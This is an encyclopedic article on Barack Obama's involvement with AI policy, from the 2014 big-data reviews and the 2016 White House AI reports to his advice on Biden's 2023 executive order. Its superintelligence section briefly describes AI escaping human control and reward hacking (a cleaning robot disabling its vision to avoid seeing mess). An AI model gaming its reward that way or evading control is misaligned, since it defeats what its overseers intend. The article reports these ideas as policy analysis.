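# Barack Obama and artificial intelligence: career, White House policy and public commentary

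## Career and science advisers before 2016

Barack Obama was president of the United States from 2009 to 2017. In the last months of his second term, his White House published the first broad federal reports on AI policy. He has kept speaking about AI, and by 2026 he was calling for laws to make it safe.

Obama graduated from Columbia University in 1983 and from Harvard Law School in 1991. He taught constitutional law at the University of Chicago from 1992 to 2004 and sat in the Illinois Senate from 1997 to 2004. He served in the US Senate from January 2005 until November 2008, when he resigned after winning the presidency. The Obama Foundation, a Chicago nonprofit founded in 2014, trains young civic leaders and has recently hosted discussions of AI. Valerie Jarrett, a former senior adviser in Obama's White House, is its chief executive, according to ABC News' *What to know about the Obama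 Presidential Center* (2026). The foundation's largest project is the Obama Presidential Center, a museum and campus on Chicago's South Side. Construction began in 2021 and the opening ceremony took place on 18 June 2026, as Klineman reported in *‘A home for hope’* (2026). The center opened to the public the next day, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Obama Presidential Center officially opens to public* (2026).

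### Technology before AI

Obama trained as a lawyer, and his first notable work on technology was about opening up government records. Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican, introduced the 2006 federal spending bill, often known by his and Obama's names, on 6 April 2006, with Obama, Thomas Carper and John McCain as co-sponsors, according to the text of the US Senate's *Federal Funding Accountability and Transparency Act of 2006* (2006). President George W. Bush signed it on 26 September. The law required the Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, to build a public website showing who receives federal grants, loans and contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Funding Accountability and Transparency Act* puts these awards at $470 billion a year in grants, $381 billion in contracts and $29 billion in direct loans. In a joint statement from Coburn's Senate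 office, Coburn and Obama called the law "a small but important step" in changing Washington's culture. The site went live in December 2007, ahead of schedule, according to their press release, Vote Smart's *Coburn and Obama Announce Launch of Website to Track Federal Spending* (2007).

By then Obama had carried the same idea into his presidential campaign. On 14 November 2007 he held a town hall meeting at Google's headquarters. In his prepared remarks, included in the campaign's *Obama Unveils Innovation Agenda at Google* (2007), he promised to put government data online "in universally accessible formats" and to let citizens track grants, contracts and lobbyists' contacts. He also promised to appoint the country's first chief technology officer, who would bring every agency up to modern standards. The outline of the agenda covers topics from network neutrality and broadband to patent reform.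 It does not mention AI, which is unsurprising because the current wave of machine learning had not yet begun.

A year later, in November 2008, the Los Angeles Times' *Obama’s pledge to name federal tech chief causes buzz* reported that Obama had not specified what the new officer would do. People in the industry were guessing whether the officer would handle policy matters like broadband access or update the government's own computers.

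The operations side mattered more than planned because Obama's 2010 health insurance law depended on an online marketplace, HealthCare.gov. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) opened the site on 1 October 2013, and it crashed within two hours. Only six people chose a plan that day, and an emergency team needed about two months to get the site working, according to GovCIO Media's *Lessons Learned Over a Decade with Health Care Marketplace*. By the end of the first enrollment period in March 2014, 5.4 million people had selected a plan through the federal marketplace, according to the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services.

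The HHS Office of Inspector General interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors and reviewed thousands of documents for its case study of the failure. Building a federal insurance exchange was hard in itself, but the inspectors put much of the blame on management. Inspector General Daniel Levinson called the "absence of clear leadership" the most critical fault because it delayed decisions and kept CMS from seeing how bad things were (Government Executive, 2016). The inspectors also found weak contracting skills and senior officials reluctant to hear bad news.

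Obama responded by bringing engineers into government. In August 2014 the White House launched the US Digital Service, a unit inside the budget office that recruited engineers and designers from industry for short terms and sent them to agencies with failing systems. Its first head, Mikey Dickerson, was a former Google engineer who had worked on the HealthCare.gov rescue. In May 2014, senior officials had argued more generally in the Executive Office of the President's *Big Data* (2014) that people with the right skills kept choosing the private sector and that the government had to remove the hiring barriers that shut them out.

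The White House still barely treated AI as a separate topic. An undated White House page listing thirteen examples of progress in technology has entries for robotics, open data, learning technologies and the first chief technology officer, but none for AI.

### The advisers

Several offices advised Obama on science and technology, and the physicist John Holdren had a leading role in three of them. From 2009 to 2017 he directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress created in 1976 and which advises the president on policy and budgets involving science and technology. The OSTP director also manages the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a set of committees, made up of federal agencies, through which the White House coordinates research policy. One of these committees produced *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the main AI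 report of the Obama years.

In his third role, Holdren co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) with the geneticist Eric Lander. PCAST gives the president advice from outside the government, and most of its members in 2014 were university scientists. The membership list in PCAST's *Big Data and Privacy* (2014) also includes people from two of the companies with the most at stake in data policy: Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google, and Craig Mundie, a senior adviser to Microsoft's chief executive.

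The US Chief Technology Officer worked alongside OSTP. Three people held the post under Obama:

- Aneesh Chopra (2009 to 2012), previously Virginia's secretary of technology
- Todd Park (2012 to 2014), a health technology entrepreneur who helped lead the HealthCare.gov rescue
- Megan Smith (2014 to 2017), a former Google executive

The question the industry had asked in 2008 never got a clear answer. The World (2017) described Chopra's office as meant to make the government and the economy more innovative, which covers both policy and operations. In February 2015 the White House added a chief data scientist, DJ Patil, who had built data teams at LinkedIn.

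The Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), made up of three economists and their staff, analyzes the economy for the president. Jason Furman chaired it from 2013 to 2017. Technology was a minor part of its work until 2016, when its staff estimated how many jobs automation might threaten.

### Early decisions that touched AI

In its 2016 report, the NSTC distinguished narrow AI, a system built for one kind of task such as translation or image recognition, from general AI, a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. The administration's decisions before 2016 all dealt with narrow systems, and officials mostly used other names for them, such as autonomy or big data.

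On 21 November 2012, Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ..." as quoted by DefenceTalk in *Pentagon* (2012). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. The directive's central rule is that both kinds must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it does not define "appropriate."

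The working part of the directive is its approval procedure. Three classes of weapon could go through the ordinary process:

- semi-autonomous weapons, on condition that one aboard an unmanned vehicle does not begin choosing its own targets when it loses contact with its operator
- autonomous weapons under human supervision that defend a crewed base or vehicle against very fast or overwhelming attacks, provided they do not select humans as targets
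- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack

Anything else needed approval from two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, once before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary could waive the review's requirements, except the legal part, if there was an urgent military need.

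Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) credits the Pentagon with the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. The policy fell well short of the ban that Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic had called for in a report released two days before Carter signed the directive. The military could still field a weapon that selects human targets if the senior officials agreed. The policy has lasted. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the original directive in January 2023, but an official told a Department of Defense reporter that the new version was "a clarification, not a major change."

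Two of Obama's research initiatives were not AI programs, and the National Science and Technology Council later credited them only with helping AI research "indirectly." In April 2013 he announced the BRAIN Initiative, with about $100 million in proposed first-year funding, to develop tools for recording how large numbers of brain cells work together. In July 2015 he signed an executive order creating the National Strategic Computing Initiative, whose aims included an exascale computer, a machine capable of a billion billion calculations per second.

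Automated decisions got much closer attention in two reports in May 2014. Both originated in Obama's 17 January speech on reforming US signals intelligence, in which he asked his counselor John Podesta to lead a 90-day review of big data and privacy. The task included asking "whether we can forge international norms on how to manage this data." The passage of the speech that PCAST quoted covers privacy, security and the free flow of information but does not mention discrimination. Podesta's group, which included Holdren and two cabinet secretaries, added discrimination and made it one of their main findings, telling Obama that big data analytics could "eclipse longstanding civil rights protections" in housing, credit, employment, health and education.

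Their argument started from a gap in the law. If a lender turns someone down because of a credit report, that person has a legal right to be told so, to see the file and to correct mistakes. By 2014 companies were also selling many other scores, which rated people on traits such as job security or suitability as a tenant. Businesses could use these much like credit scores, but the same rights did not apply, and the sellers kept their data and methods largely secret. A person harmed by such a score might never learn that it existed. The Executive Office of the President described the danger as digital "redlining," after banks' old practice of drawing lines around neighborhoods where they would not lend.

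Podesta's group stressed that this could happen unintentionally. Some retailers had used an algorithm that based discounts on customers' estimated locations, and people in richer areas got better prices. The group acknowledged that weak competition in poorer neighborhoods might have been the cause. In Boston, city staff had a phone app that detected potholes from the jolts of a moving car. Because poor and elderly residents were less likely to own smartphones, simply releasing the app to the public could have steered repairs toward wealthy streets. The developers recognized this in time and gave the app first to road inspectors, who cover the whole city.

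The best numbers concern E-Verify, the federal database that employers use to check whether a new hire may work in the United States. A 2009 evaluation found that the system initially failed to confirm 0.3 percent of eligible citizens and 2.1 percent of eligible non-citizens. Podesta's group presented later results as progress because initial mismatch rates fell over five years by 60 percent for citizens and 30 percent for non-citizens. But since the rate fell more for citizens, the ratio of the non-citizen rate to the citizen rate grew by three quarters.

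The group proposed modest remedies. It asked the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and two other agencies to build the technical expertise to spot discriminatory uses of data, and to plan how they would investigate violations of existing law. It also asked the CEA to study the practice of charging different customers different prices. The White House (2014) summary mentions preventing "new modes of discrimination," but the requests for new legislation in the six main recommendations concerned privacy and data breaches.

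PCAST had the narrower job of judging what was technically feasible, and its members came closer to describing AI itself. They explained how programs learn patterns from examples that people have labeled, or find patterns without labels. One program found from images on the web that cats were a popular subject. They also explained that such programs can be unfair because a pattern that holds for a group may not hold for a given member, and the wrong guesses may fall disproportionately on the poor, the elderly or minorities. PCAST suggested standards for accuracy and a way for people to correct their records.

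Its main recommendation was to regulate the uses of data more than its collection. The reasoning is that nobody can know at the time of collection what a later analysis will reveal, and that almost no one reads the notices they consent to. This advice also suited companies whose business depends on collecting data. Schmidt and Mundie were two of the nine members of the working group behind the report, and Mundie had just published an article in *Foreign Affairs* arguing for the same shift. Two academics led the group, however, and the technical argument is sound regardless of who makes it. Enforcement is the harder problem, because a rule about uses only works if someone can see those uses, and Podesta's group had just found that the companies selling scores kept their uses of data largely hidden.

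Smith, Patil and Cecilia Muñoz, who directed the Domestic Policy Council, took the subject further in May 2016 with a report on big data and civil rights that used case studies from lending, hiring, higher education and criminal justice. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil called the report "remarkable" in mathbabe's *White House report on big data and civil rights* (2016). When the National Science and Technology Council addressed AI that October, its staff described worries about justice and accountability in automated decisions as "the same concerns" that Podesta's group and PCAST had raised in 2014.

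## The White House turns to AI, 2016

In early May 2016 Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and then deputy US chief technology officer, announced a series of public workshops on AI and a working group to bring federal agencies together. In his White House announcement he listed jobs, safety and regulation among the hard questions and warned that AI systems can "behave in surprising ways." Fortune (2016) reported plans for four workshops, but five took place, in Seattle, Washington, D.C., Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and New York. More than 2,000 people attended.

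The working group became the NSTC's Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. Felten chaired it with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Terah Lyons, a policy adviser to Megan Smith, was its executive secretary. Twenty departments and agencies, including the CIA and the Social Security Administration, had seats. OSTP also asked the public for written comments and received 161 by late July. Holdren and Smith signed the cover letter of the finished report on 12 October, five months after the subcommittee began. Jason Furman, who chaired the CEA, spoke at the New York workshop. In December, he signed a second report, on jobs, with Holdren, Smith and two other officials.

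Officials wrote both reports. Obama's own views, which he gave in a magazine conversation that autumn, differ from the reports in a few places.

### Rules, research and standards

The National Science and Technology Council recommended regulating AI through the products that contain it, rather than through a general AI law or an AI regulator. If a car or an aircraft contains AI, the council said, the agency that already regulates that product should first check whether its existing rules cover the risk, and adapt them if they do not. The agency should consider the risks that AI removes as well as those it adds, and look for ways to keep compliance costs low. Most people who submitted comments agreed that broad regulation of AI would be a mistake "at this time," though they were a self-selected group. Robohub's *White House releases reports focusing on opportunities and challenges of AI* (2016)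 also reported to robotics researchers that the White House was not pushing for broad regulation.

The Federal Aviation Administration's rule for small commercial drones, in force from August 2016, allowed flights only in daylight, at up to 400 feet and within the operator's sight. The agency planned to relax these limits as evidence of safe operation came in. Self-driving cars were a harder case. The United States has about one road death per 100 million vehicle miles, so a car that matches human drivers must handle many rare situations, and its developers need data on them. Carmakers had no equivalent of the airlines' system for sharing incident reports, so the NSTC asked the Department of Transportation to get companies and researchers to share more safety data.

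Regulating AI product by product makes sense when the AI is part of a product that already has a regulator. It works much less well for a general-purpose language model, which the same person may use for medical questions, legal drafts and programming. No such product was on the market in 2016, so it would be unfair to blame the subcommittee for missing it, but its approach depended on AI staying narrow.

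The NSTC restated a general US policy, already in law, that international standards should be voluntary, industry-led and open to all who have a stake in them. The State Department listed three AI topics to watch abroad: privacy, the safety of autonomous vehicles and long-term employment.

The subcommittee gave firmer advice where the government itself used AI. It said agencies that let AI influence important decisions about individuals should test those systems for accuracy and fairness. Agencies that funded such systems through grants to states and cities should review the grant terms to ensure the money bought tools supported by evidence. The subcommittee also returned to the 2014 concern about unintended discrimination, with a clearer example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt. If a company trains a program to spot fake names on user accounts, the program may learn to distrust unusual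 first names, because fake names are often unique. It would then wrongly flag people from a small ethnic group with its own naming customs more often than others. This can happen without any intent to discriminate, even if the data represent the population perfectly, because the group is small.

Research funding was the other main theme. The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the NSTC wanted a steady increase, especially for basic research. Companies do too little basic research because they pay its full cost but capture only part of the benefit. According to economic studies the NSTC cited, total research spending was between a quarter and half of the best level for growth. A companion document, the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan, came out at the same time to guide how federal research money should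 be allocated, according to Popular Science's *The White House Sizes Up The Future Of Artificial Intelligence*.

### The case for setting superintelligence aside

The subcommittee also took up the fear that AI might one day escape human control. It described the scenario fairly: a capable enough system designs a better one, which designs a better one again, until machines are far ahead of people, who might end up powerless or extinct. It then concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy." The argument has roughly four steps:

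1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. The best way to prepare for extreme risks is to work on the milder security, privacy and safety risks that already exist, while paying for some research on longer-term ones.
3. A government that thought the extreme fear was baseless would have good reason to do nearly all of this anyway.
4. So the right policies for the near and medium term are "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fear is justified, and the fear should not be the main driver of policy.

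The best support for the second step is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," a paper that several workshop speakers cited. Its first author, Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop. The paper describes ways a cleaning robot could go wrong. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it may switch off its vision. It may knock over a vase because that is faster, or try a wet mop on an electrical outlet. It may learn habits in a factory that are dangerous in an office. Since people cannot check every item it throws away, it has to learn from occasional feedback what they would want to keep. These are ordinary engineering problems, but a much more capable system could have the same ones with far worse results, so research on them is worth funding on either view of superintelligence.

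The third step is weaker. Even where the two views lead to the same kind of policy, they can lead to very different levels of spending. Someone who gives human extinction a 5 percent chance would want to spend far more on controlling advanced systems than someone who thinks it impossible, and both could call their policy "investing in research."

Some measures are also hard to justify without the fear of superintelligence. A government might require a license to train the most capable models, claim the power to halt a training run, limit the use of AI to develop its successors, or negotiate a treaty that slows development everywhere and lets inspectors verify compliance. These measures might have some side benefits, such as protection against cyberattacks, but they would mostly delay useful products if superintelligence is impossible or harmless. If the fear is justified, they could be among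 the most important things a government does.

There was a decent case for leaving such controls out in 2016. Nobody knew what a dangerous system would look like, and a licensing law written then would probably have covered the wrong things. But treaties, inspectors and legal powers take years to set up, so the case for waiting depended on the forecast that general AI was still far off.

That step was shakier than the NSTC's wording suggests. The report cites expert estimates that ranged from 2030 to centuries away. It also cites a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. And it cites a review which found that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. The subcommittee did have a reason to be skeptical, since AI researchers had a long record of optimism. Herbert Simon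 predicted in 1957 that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, and it took 40 years. But a poor forecasting record is a reason for wide uncertainty, which is different from confidence in a late date. (The covering letter in October called human-level AI within 20 years "very unlikely," and the one in December only "unlikely." This may be no more than editing.)

The NSTC did build in a partial safeguard. Recommendations 10 to 12 asked the subcommittee to track progress and brief senior officials, the government to watch AI in other countries, and companies to tell the government when milestones were near. Researchers at the workshops had suggested three kinds of milestone on the way to general AI:

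- one system that handles broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that does all routine housework as well as a person
- one method that does work which previously needed several
- a solution to a specific technical problem, most often "transfer learning," in which a program trained for one task picks up related ones much faster

The NSTC's example of transfer was a program that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. As of late 2026, ordinary language models do all of these. The same basic kind of neural network handles text, images and speech. AI agents often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. People still disagree about whether this amounts to general AI as the NSTC defined it. In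 2016 the NSTC expected the "broad chasm" it saw between narrow and general AI to last for decades, but much of it closed within ten years.

The government could in principle have used monitoring to decide when to reconsider. The weak point was recommendation 12, which relied on companies' goodwill. The NSTC recognized that competition might make commercial labs more secretive, though they still published their findings regularly.

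### Which jobs seemed at risk

The Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016) followed on 20 December, a month before Obama left office. Its best-known figures are two estimates of the share of jobs that machines might take over in the next decade or two, 9 percent and 47 percent. They differ mostly because the lower estimate was based on the tasks within each job rather than on whole occupations.

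Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford asked AI experts to classify whole occupations by whether foreseeable technology could replace them, and estimated that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk. Researchers at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, objected that machines take over tasks, and that most occupations involve several different tasks. A school bus driver also looks after children, so a self-driving bus would change the job without eliminating it. They counted only jobs that automation could displace completely, and estimated that 9 percent were at risk.

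The CEA used the task approach for its own estimate of driving jobs. For each occupation, it judged how much of the work was driving and then what share of the jobs self-driving vehicles could threaten. The share was 80 to 100 percent for heavy truck drivers and 30 to 40 percent for school bus drivers. In total, the CEA estimated that 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs could be threatened or substantially altered. It stressed that the estimate excluded any new jobs and that the change could take decades.

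None of these figures forecasts unemployment. Shrinking and closing businesses already eliminate about 6 percent of US jobs every three months, and other businesses create slightly more. If Frey and Osborne's 47 percent of jobs disappeared evenly over 20 years, quarterly losses would rise by only about 0.6 percentage points. The Executive Office of the President was more worried about job losses concentrated in particular occupations, because a trucker whose whole occupation is shrinking can't simply move to another trucking company. Workers who lose their jobs in plant closures and similar events still earn at least 10 percent less a decade later.

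The CEA then sorted Frey and Osborne's results by pay and reported that 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, compared with 31 percent of those paying $20 to $40 and 4 percent of those paying more. The accompanying chart labels these numbers as the median probability of automation in each pay band, not the share of jobs. On either measure, the risk fell sharply as pay rose. The OECD team found a similar pattern for education: 44 percent of workers who had not finished high school held highly automatable jobs, against 1 percent of those with a bachelor's degree. In February, Obama had sent Congress data showing that the lowest-paid workers were the most exposed, according to Business Insider's *President Obama hints at supporting unconditional free money*.

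The reasoning behind this pattern came from the previous few decades. Computers had replaced filing clerks and switchboard operators, whose work followed predictable rules, and had made people who solve problems for a living more productive. AI in 2016 was good at finding patterns but had little creativity, judgment or social skill, which well-paid jobs tend to need, so the economists expected it to have similar effects. They also expected jobs that need nimble hands to last, because robots were clumsy. Language models have since undermined part of this reasoning, because they are good at writing and programming, which are well-paid work. The December report contains a hint of this in a speculative box on "the end of work", which notes that AI was getting better at translation, basic writing and even composing music.

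In their report on lost jobs, the officials proposed three strategies. The first was to invest in AI. Furman's biggest worry about AI was that the country did not have enough of it. US productivity growth had fallen from 2.5 percent a year in the decade after 1995 to 1.0 percent in the decade after 2005, and slow productivity growth holds back wages.

The second strategy was education and training, from preschool to free community college. The United States spent 0.1 percent of GDP on programs that help people into new work, while other OECD countries averaged 0.6 percent. Its largest federal training program reached only about 175,000 people a year. Increasing funding sixfold would match Germany's spending as a share of GDP and retrain another 2.5 million people a year.

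The third was to support workers directly. Fewer than one in three unemployed Americans received unemployment benefits, and the officials wanted every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits. They also proposed wage insurance and steps to give workers more bargaining power. If AI displaced a large share of the workforce, they would expand unemployment insurance further and add programs to create jobs.

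The officials wrote that most of these measures would matter even without AI. The NSTC had made the same argument about superintelligence, but it is stronger here because a laid-off worker needs income and a new job whatever caused the layoff, and officials can expand benefits after losses begin, though less easily than beforehand. The bigger obstacle was political, since nearly all of the measures needed money from Congress and the team proposing them had a month left in office.

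### Obama's conversation with Joi Ito

Obama guest-edited the November 2016 issue of the technology magazine WIRED and chose to discuss AI with Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, according to MIT News. They met at the White House in August, and WIRED published the conversation online on 12 October, the same date as the NSTC report's covering letter.

Obama's view of superintelligence was close to that of his officials. He said that science fiction is about "generalized AI" that outsmarts people, but that his top science advisers had given him the impression that this was "still a reasonably long way away." The Washington Examiner's *Obama geeks out over artificial intelligence* quotes him adding that it was worth thinking about anyway, because it raises questions about choice and free will that also apply to specialized AI, his term for narrow AI. He said specialized AI was already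 used in medicine, transportation and the power grid.

The danger Obama took most seriously was a narrow system in the wrong hands. His example was an algorithm whose only job is to get the nuclear codes and launch missiles. If it teaches itself and is very good at that job, "then you've got problems," he said, as quoted by Uproxx. Such a system could cause a catastrophe without general intelligence. He had told his national security team not to worry "as much yet" about machines taking over the world, and to worry about hostile states and groups breaking into systems.

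In a passage reproduced by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *President Obama Talks About AI Risk, Cybersecurity, and More* (2016), Obama compared cyberattacks to pandemics. Walls don't stop a flu virus, he argued, so governments need early warning and fast vaccine production. He thought a similar model could help with "the AI threats." The NSTC was also hopeful about this kind of defense. In August 2016 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA had held the final of a contest between autonomous systems that find and patch software flaws.

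Obama went further than the NSTC on international restraint. He said that norms and "verification mechanisms" for cybersecurity, and for AI in particular, were in their infancy. He argued that the United States, as the leading cyber power, should tell other countries, "We're willing to restrain ourselves if you are willing to restrain yourselves" (Boing Boing, 2016). He admitted that Russia, China and Iran might not share American norms. The NSTC's recommendations on international cooperation covered dialogue and joint research, but not mutual limits or how to verify them.

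Obama wanted government to have "a relatively light touch" at first and to spend heavily on research, according to Futurism's *Obama*. He said government has to get "a little bit more" involved as a technology matures, so that the rules reflect widely shared values. He gave the example of a self-driving car that can avoid a pedestrian only by hitting a wall and killing its passenger, and asked who would be "setting up those rules" for what the car does.

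Obama raised the subject of jobs himself. He said most people were worried about whether a machine would replace them, not about the singularity. He called himself an optimist because earlier technologies had created new jobs and raised living standards. But he expected low-wage, low-skill workers to become "more and more redundant" and their pay to suffer, while a small group at the top took more of the gains. He had made a milder version of the point in June, when Bloomberg Businessweek asked him about a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. BIEN's *United States President Obama discusses basic income* (2016) reported that he neither endorsed nor rejected the idea, but said automation and globalization would force the country to re-examine its "social compact."

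Obama was somewhat warmer toward a universal income when he spoke with Ito. He said the country would debate whether it was the right model, and whether the public would accept it, over "the next 10 or 20 years." He also said that as computers do more of the work, the link between how much people work and how much they earn gets weaker, and society will have to decide again what it wants to pay for. He mentioned teachers, nurses, caregivers, artists and parents who stay at home. BIEN, a network that promotes research and discussion on basic income, thought these might be his most sympathetic comments on the idea so far. The summary of the December report does not include a basic income among its proposals.

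He also told Ito that AI would displace some high-skill jobs, where the work is "repeatable" and a computer can do it. Two months later, the CEA estimated that only 4 percent of the best-paid jobs would come under pressure. Obama's remark was vaguer, but closer to his warnings about white-collar work in the 2020s.

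## Out of office: automation, disinformation and the Biden order, 2017 to 2024

In his farewell address in Chicago, ten days before his presidency ended, Obama said "the next wave of economic dislocations" would come from automation rather than from overseas, and that automation was making "a lot of good, middle class jobs obsolete." The official text appears alongside the White House's *The President's Weekly Address* (2017). Obama called for a "new social compact" with better education, more power for workers to unionize, an updated safety net and a tax code that the biggest winners could not avoid. Much of this was already in the December report on jobs, but his economists had found that low-paid work was the most exposed, while Obama was now warning about the middle class.

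He repeated the warning in May at a food technology summit in Milan, his first speech to an international audience since leaving office. Self-driving vehicles would be safer, he said, but 3 or 4 million Americans who drive for a living would be out of work. The CEA's estimate was lower and included jobs that would change without disappearing, a distinction Obama did not make, at least in Fortune (2017)'s paraphrase. He also admitted that as president he had not entirely succeeded in planning for the industries that technology would eliminate in 20 or 30 years.

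He proposed spreading work among more people. He objected to an economy in which a few people work 80 or 90 hours a week for huge incomes while redundant workers struggle to support their families, and said this was not "a sustainable mechanism for democracy." He thought work gives people dignity and status as well as money, which may be why he wanted to share out the work as well as the income.

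### What survived of the 2016 program

The Trump administration issued a new edition of the Obama administration's research plan in 2019, and the Biden administration issued another in 2023. The White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) reuses text from both earlier plans, keeps eight existing strategies and adds a ninth, on international collaboration. The NSTC subcommittee behind the main 2016 report was still assigning work to the agencies' AI research group.

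Donald Trump's February 2019 executive order made AI a federal priority but left the levels of research spending and education funding unsettled, according to the American Action Forum's *What's in the New Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (2019). Obama's officials had wanted to increase both. Most of their proposals for laid-off workers were not adopted. Congress never created a general wage insurance program or required every state to offer 26 weeks of unemployment benefits.

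The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that often sides with industry, published *Trump and Biden's Visions for 21st Century Tech* in 2024. In it, the foundation's Daniel Castro credited the Trump administration with launching the current US strategy on AI. That gives Obama's officials too little credit, since they produced the research plan.

### The Stanford speech

On 21 April 2022 Obama gave an hour-long speech on online disinformation at a Stanford symposium that his foundation co-hosted, according to Stanford News' *'Regulation has to be part of the answer' to combating online disinformation*. In his farewell address he had worried that people were retreating into "bubbles," including their social media feeds, and accepting only information that fit their opinions. By 2022 he had a more specific explanation for this.

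Obama said that some of the trouble was an unavoidable result of connecting billions of people at once, and that the rest came from companies' choices. Early search engines aimed to be comprehensive, relevant and fast. Social media companies wanted to sell more advertising, so they collected more data and designed their products for personalization and engagement, and inflammatory posts turned out to be engaging. Russian operatives could then study how Facebook and YouTube ranked posts and write material that would reach millions of Americans. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2022) gives the speech as Obama delivered it.

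Obama cited one experiment, cautioning that it was a single study. Researchers paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for almost a month, and their views on some issues moved by five to ten points. This suggests that people's opinions respond to what they watch. But the experiment studied television, so it doesn't measure how much harm a ranking algorithm does.

His main remedy was transparency. He argued that what platforms promote matters more than what people post, and that outsiders can't see how platforms choose what to promote. He compared them to a meatpacking company, which may keep its technique for preserving hot dogs secret from the public but has to tell the meat inspector. He said platforms should likewise have to show researchers and regulators how their products work, and pointed to a bipartisan Senate bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, and the European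 Union's Digital Services Act as examples. He doubted that Congress should fully repeal Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for most of what users post, but he was open to a higher standard of care for advertising.

Obama discussed AI only briefly, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He expected it to make disinformation more sophisticated, and said he had watched a deepfake, a realistic AI-made video, of himself saying things he never said. He said that without standards, the implications for elections, courts and the rules of evidence were "frightening and profound."

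In the *Fortune* article *Barack Obama preaches about Big Tech becoming too powerful. Is anyone listening?*, Carpenter (2022) called Obama "a poor messenger with an uninspiring message." He was an awkward critic of the industry. Google's Eric Schmidt had sat on his science council, and Obama told the Stanford audience that sites like MySpace, Meetup and Facebook had gotten him elected. He did admit a mistake, saying it still bothered him that before the 2016 election he had not understood how susceptible Americans had become to lies and conspiracy theories.

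Obama later used the history of social media to argue for regulating AI early. In October 2023 he wrote that a small group of people had built social media with almost no oversight, and that by the time the harm became clear, "much of the damage had already been done." Santa Cruz Works' *Obama on Biden's Executive Order* reproduces the statement. In 2016 he had recommended to Joi Ito that regulation start with a light touch. Social media showed him the risk of that approach, because the companies were rich and their products were everywhere before Congress did much. He wanted AI companies to disclose their safety tests and someone independent to check them, much as inspectors check meat.

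### Advising Biden

Obama and President Joe Biden discussed AI by phone in June 2023 and then over lunch at the White House, according to NBC News' *Biden quietly tapped Obama to help shape his AI strategy*. At Biden's request, Obama spent about five months privately advising chief of staff Jeff Zients, his deputy Bruce Reed and national security adviser Jake Sullivan, partly over Zoom. The two teams were in touch about a dozen times. Aides said Biden had never before asked Obama to help shape a major policy.

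Both men's offices confirmed that Obama had a role, according to the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months to shape the White House's AI approach* (2023). He also discussed with Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, how Congress should handle AI. Zients said in a statement that Obama's advice had been "critical to our aggressive strategy," Landers and Barr (2023) reported in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* for ABC News. Obama mentioned his conversations with the administration in an interview on the day Biden signed the order.

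Most of the detail comes from unnamed aides. They gave the number of contacts and described meetings in which Obama pressed AI companies about bias and discrimination as well as national security. They also said he had laid groundwork for the companies' voluntary agreement to have their models tested before release. If true, that would be his most important contribution, but no company confirmed it in these reports.

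Landers and Barr also wrote, citing aides, that Obama "helped draft" the policy. But the aides described advice and outreach, and none of the three news reports identifies a provision that he wrote or proposed, so it seems safest to call him an adviser on the order rather than an author. Biden himself was closely involved. His final review of the order was supposed to take 30 minutes and took 70, according to Fortune (2023).

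Biden signed the executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results and other key information with the government, and directed agencies to write safety guidelines and address discrimination. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

In his statement that day, Obama praised the order and urged Congress to fund the work. He listed extreme risks, such as someone using AI to create a new strain of smallpox or access nuclear codes, and said other harms "could end up being far more common," including the loss of a shared basis of facts. In 2016 he had thought advanced AI systems were a long way off, but the groups he recommended in the statement included the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making such systems act as people intend.

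### The Decoder interview

Hours after the signing, Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of The Verge, interviewed Obama for the podcast *Decoder*. The edited transcript came out in November and is available in AIPressRoom's *Barack Obama on AI, free speech, and the future of the internet*.

Obama said people in 2016 had thought AI was promising but that "we may be overhyping how quick it's going to come." Now, he said, even the developers of large language models were finding that it moved faster than they had expected. A technology executive he considered sober had told him that the best comparison for AI was electricity. Obama said that the more he looked into AI, the more he believed it would be as disruptive as its proponents expected. He also recalled asking John Holdren and John Podesta to lead the 2016 work, but he was probably merging two projects, since Podesta led the 2014 review of big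 data and left the White House in early 2015.

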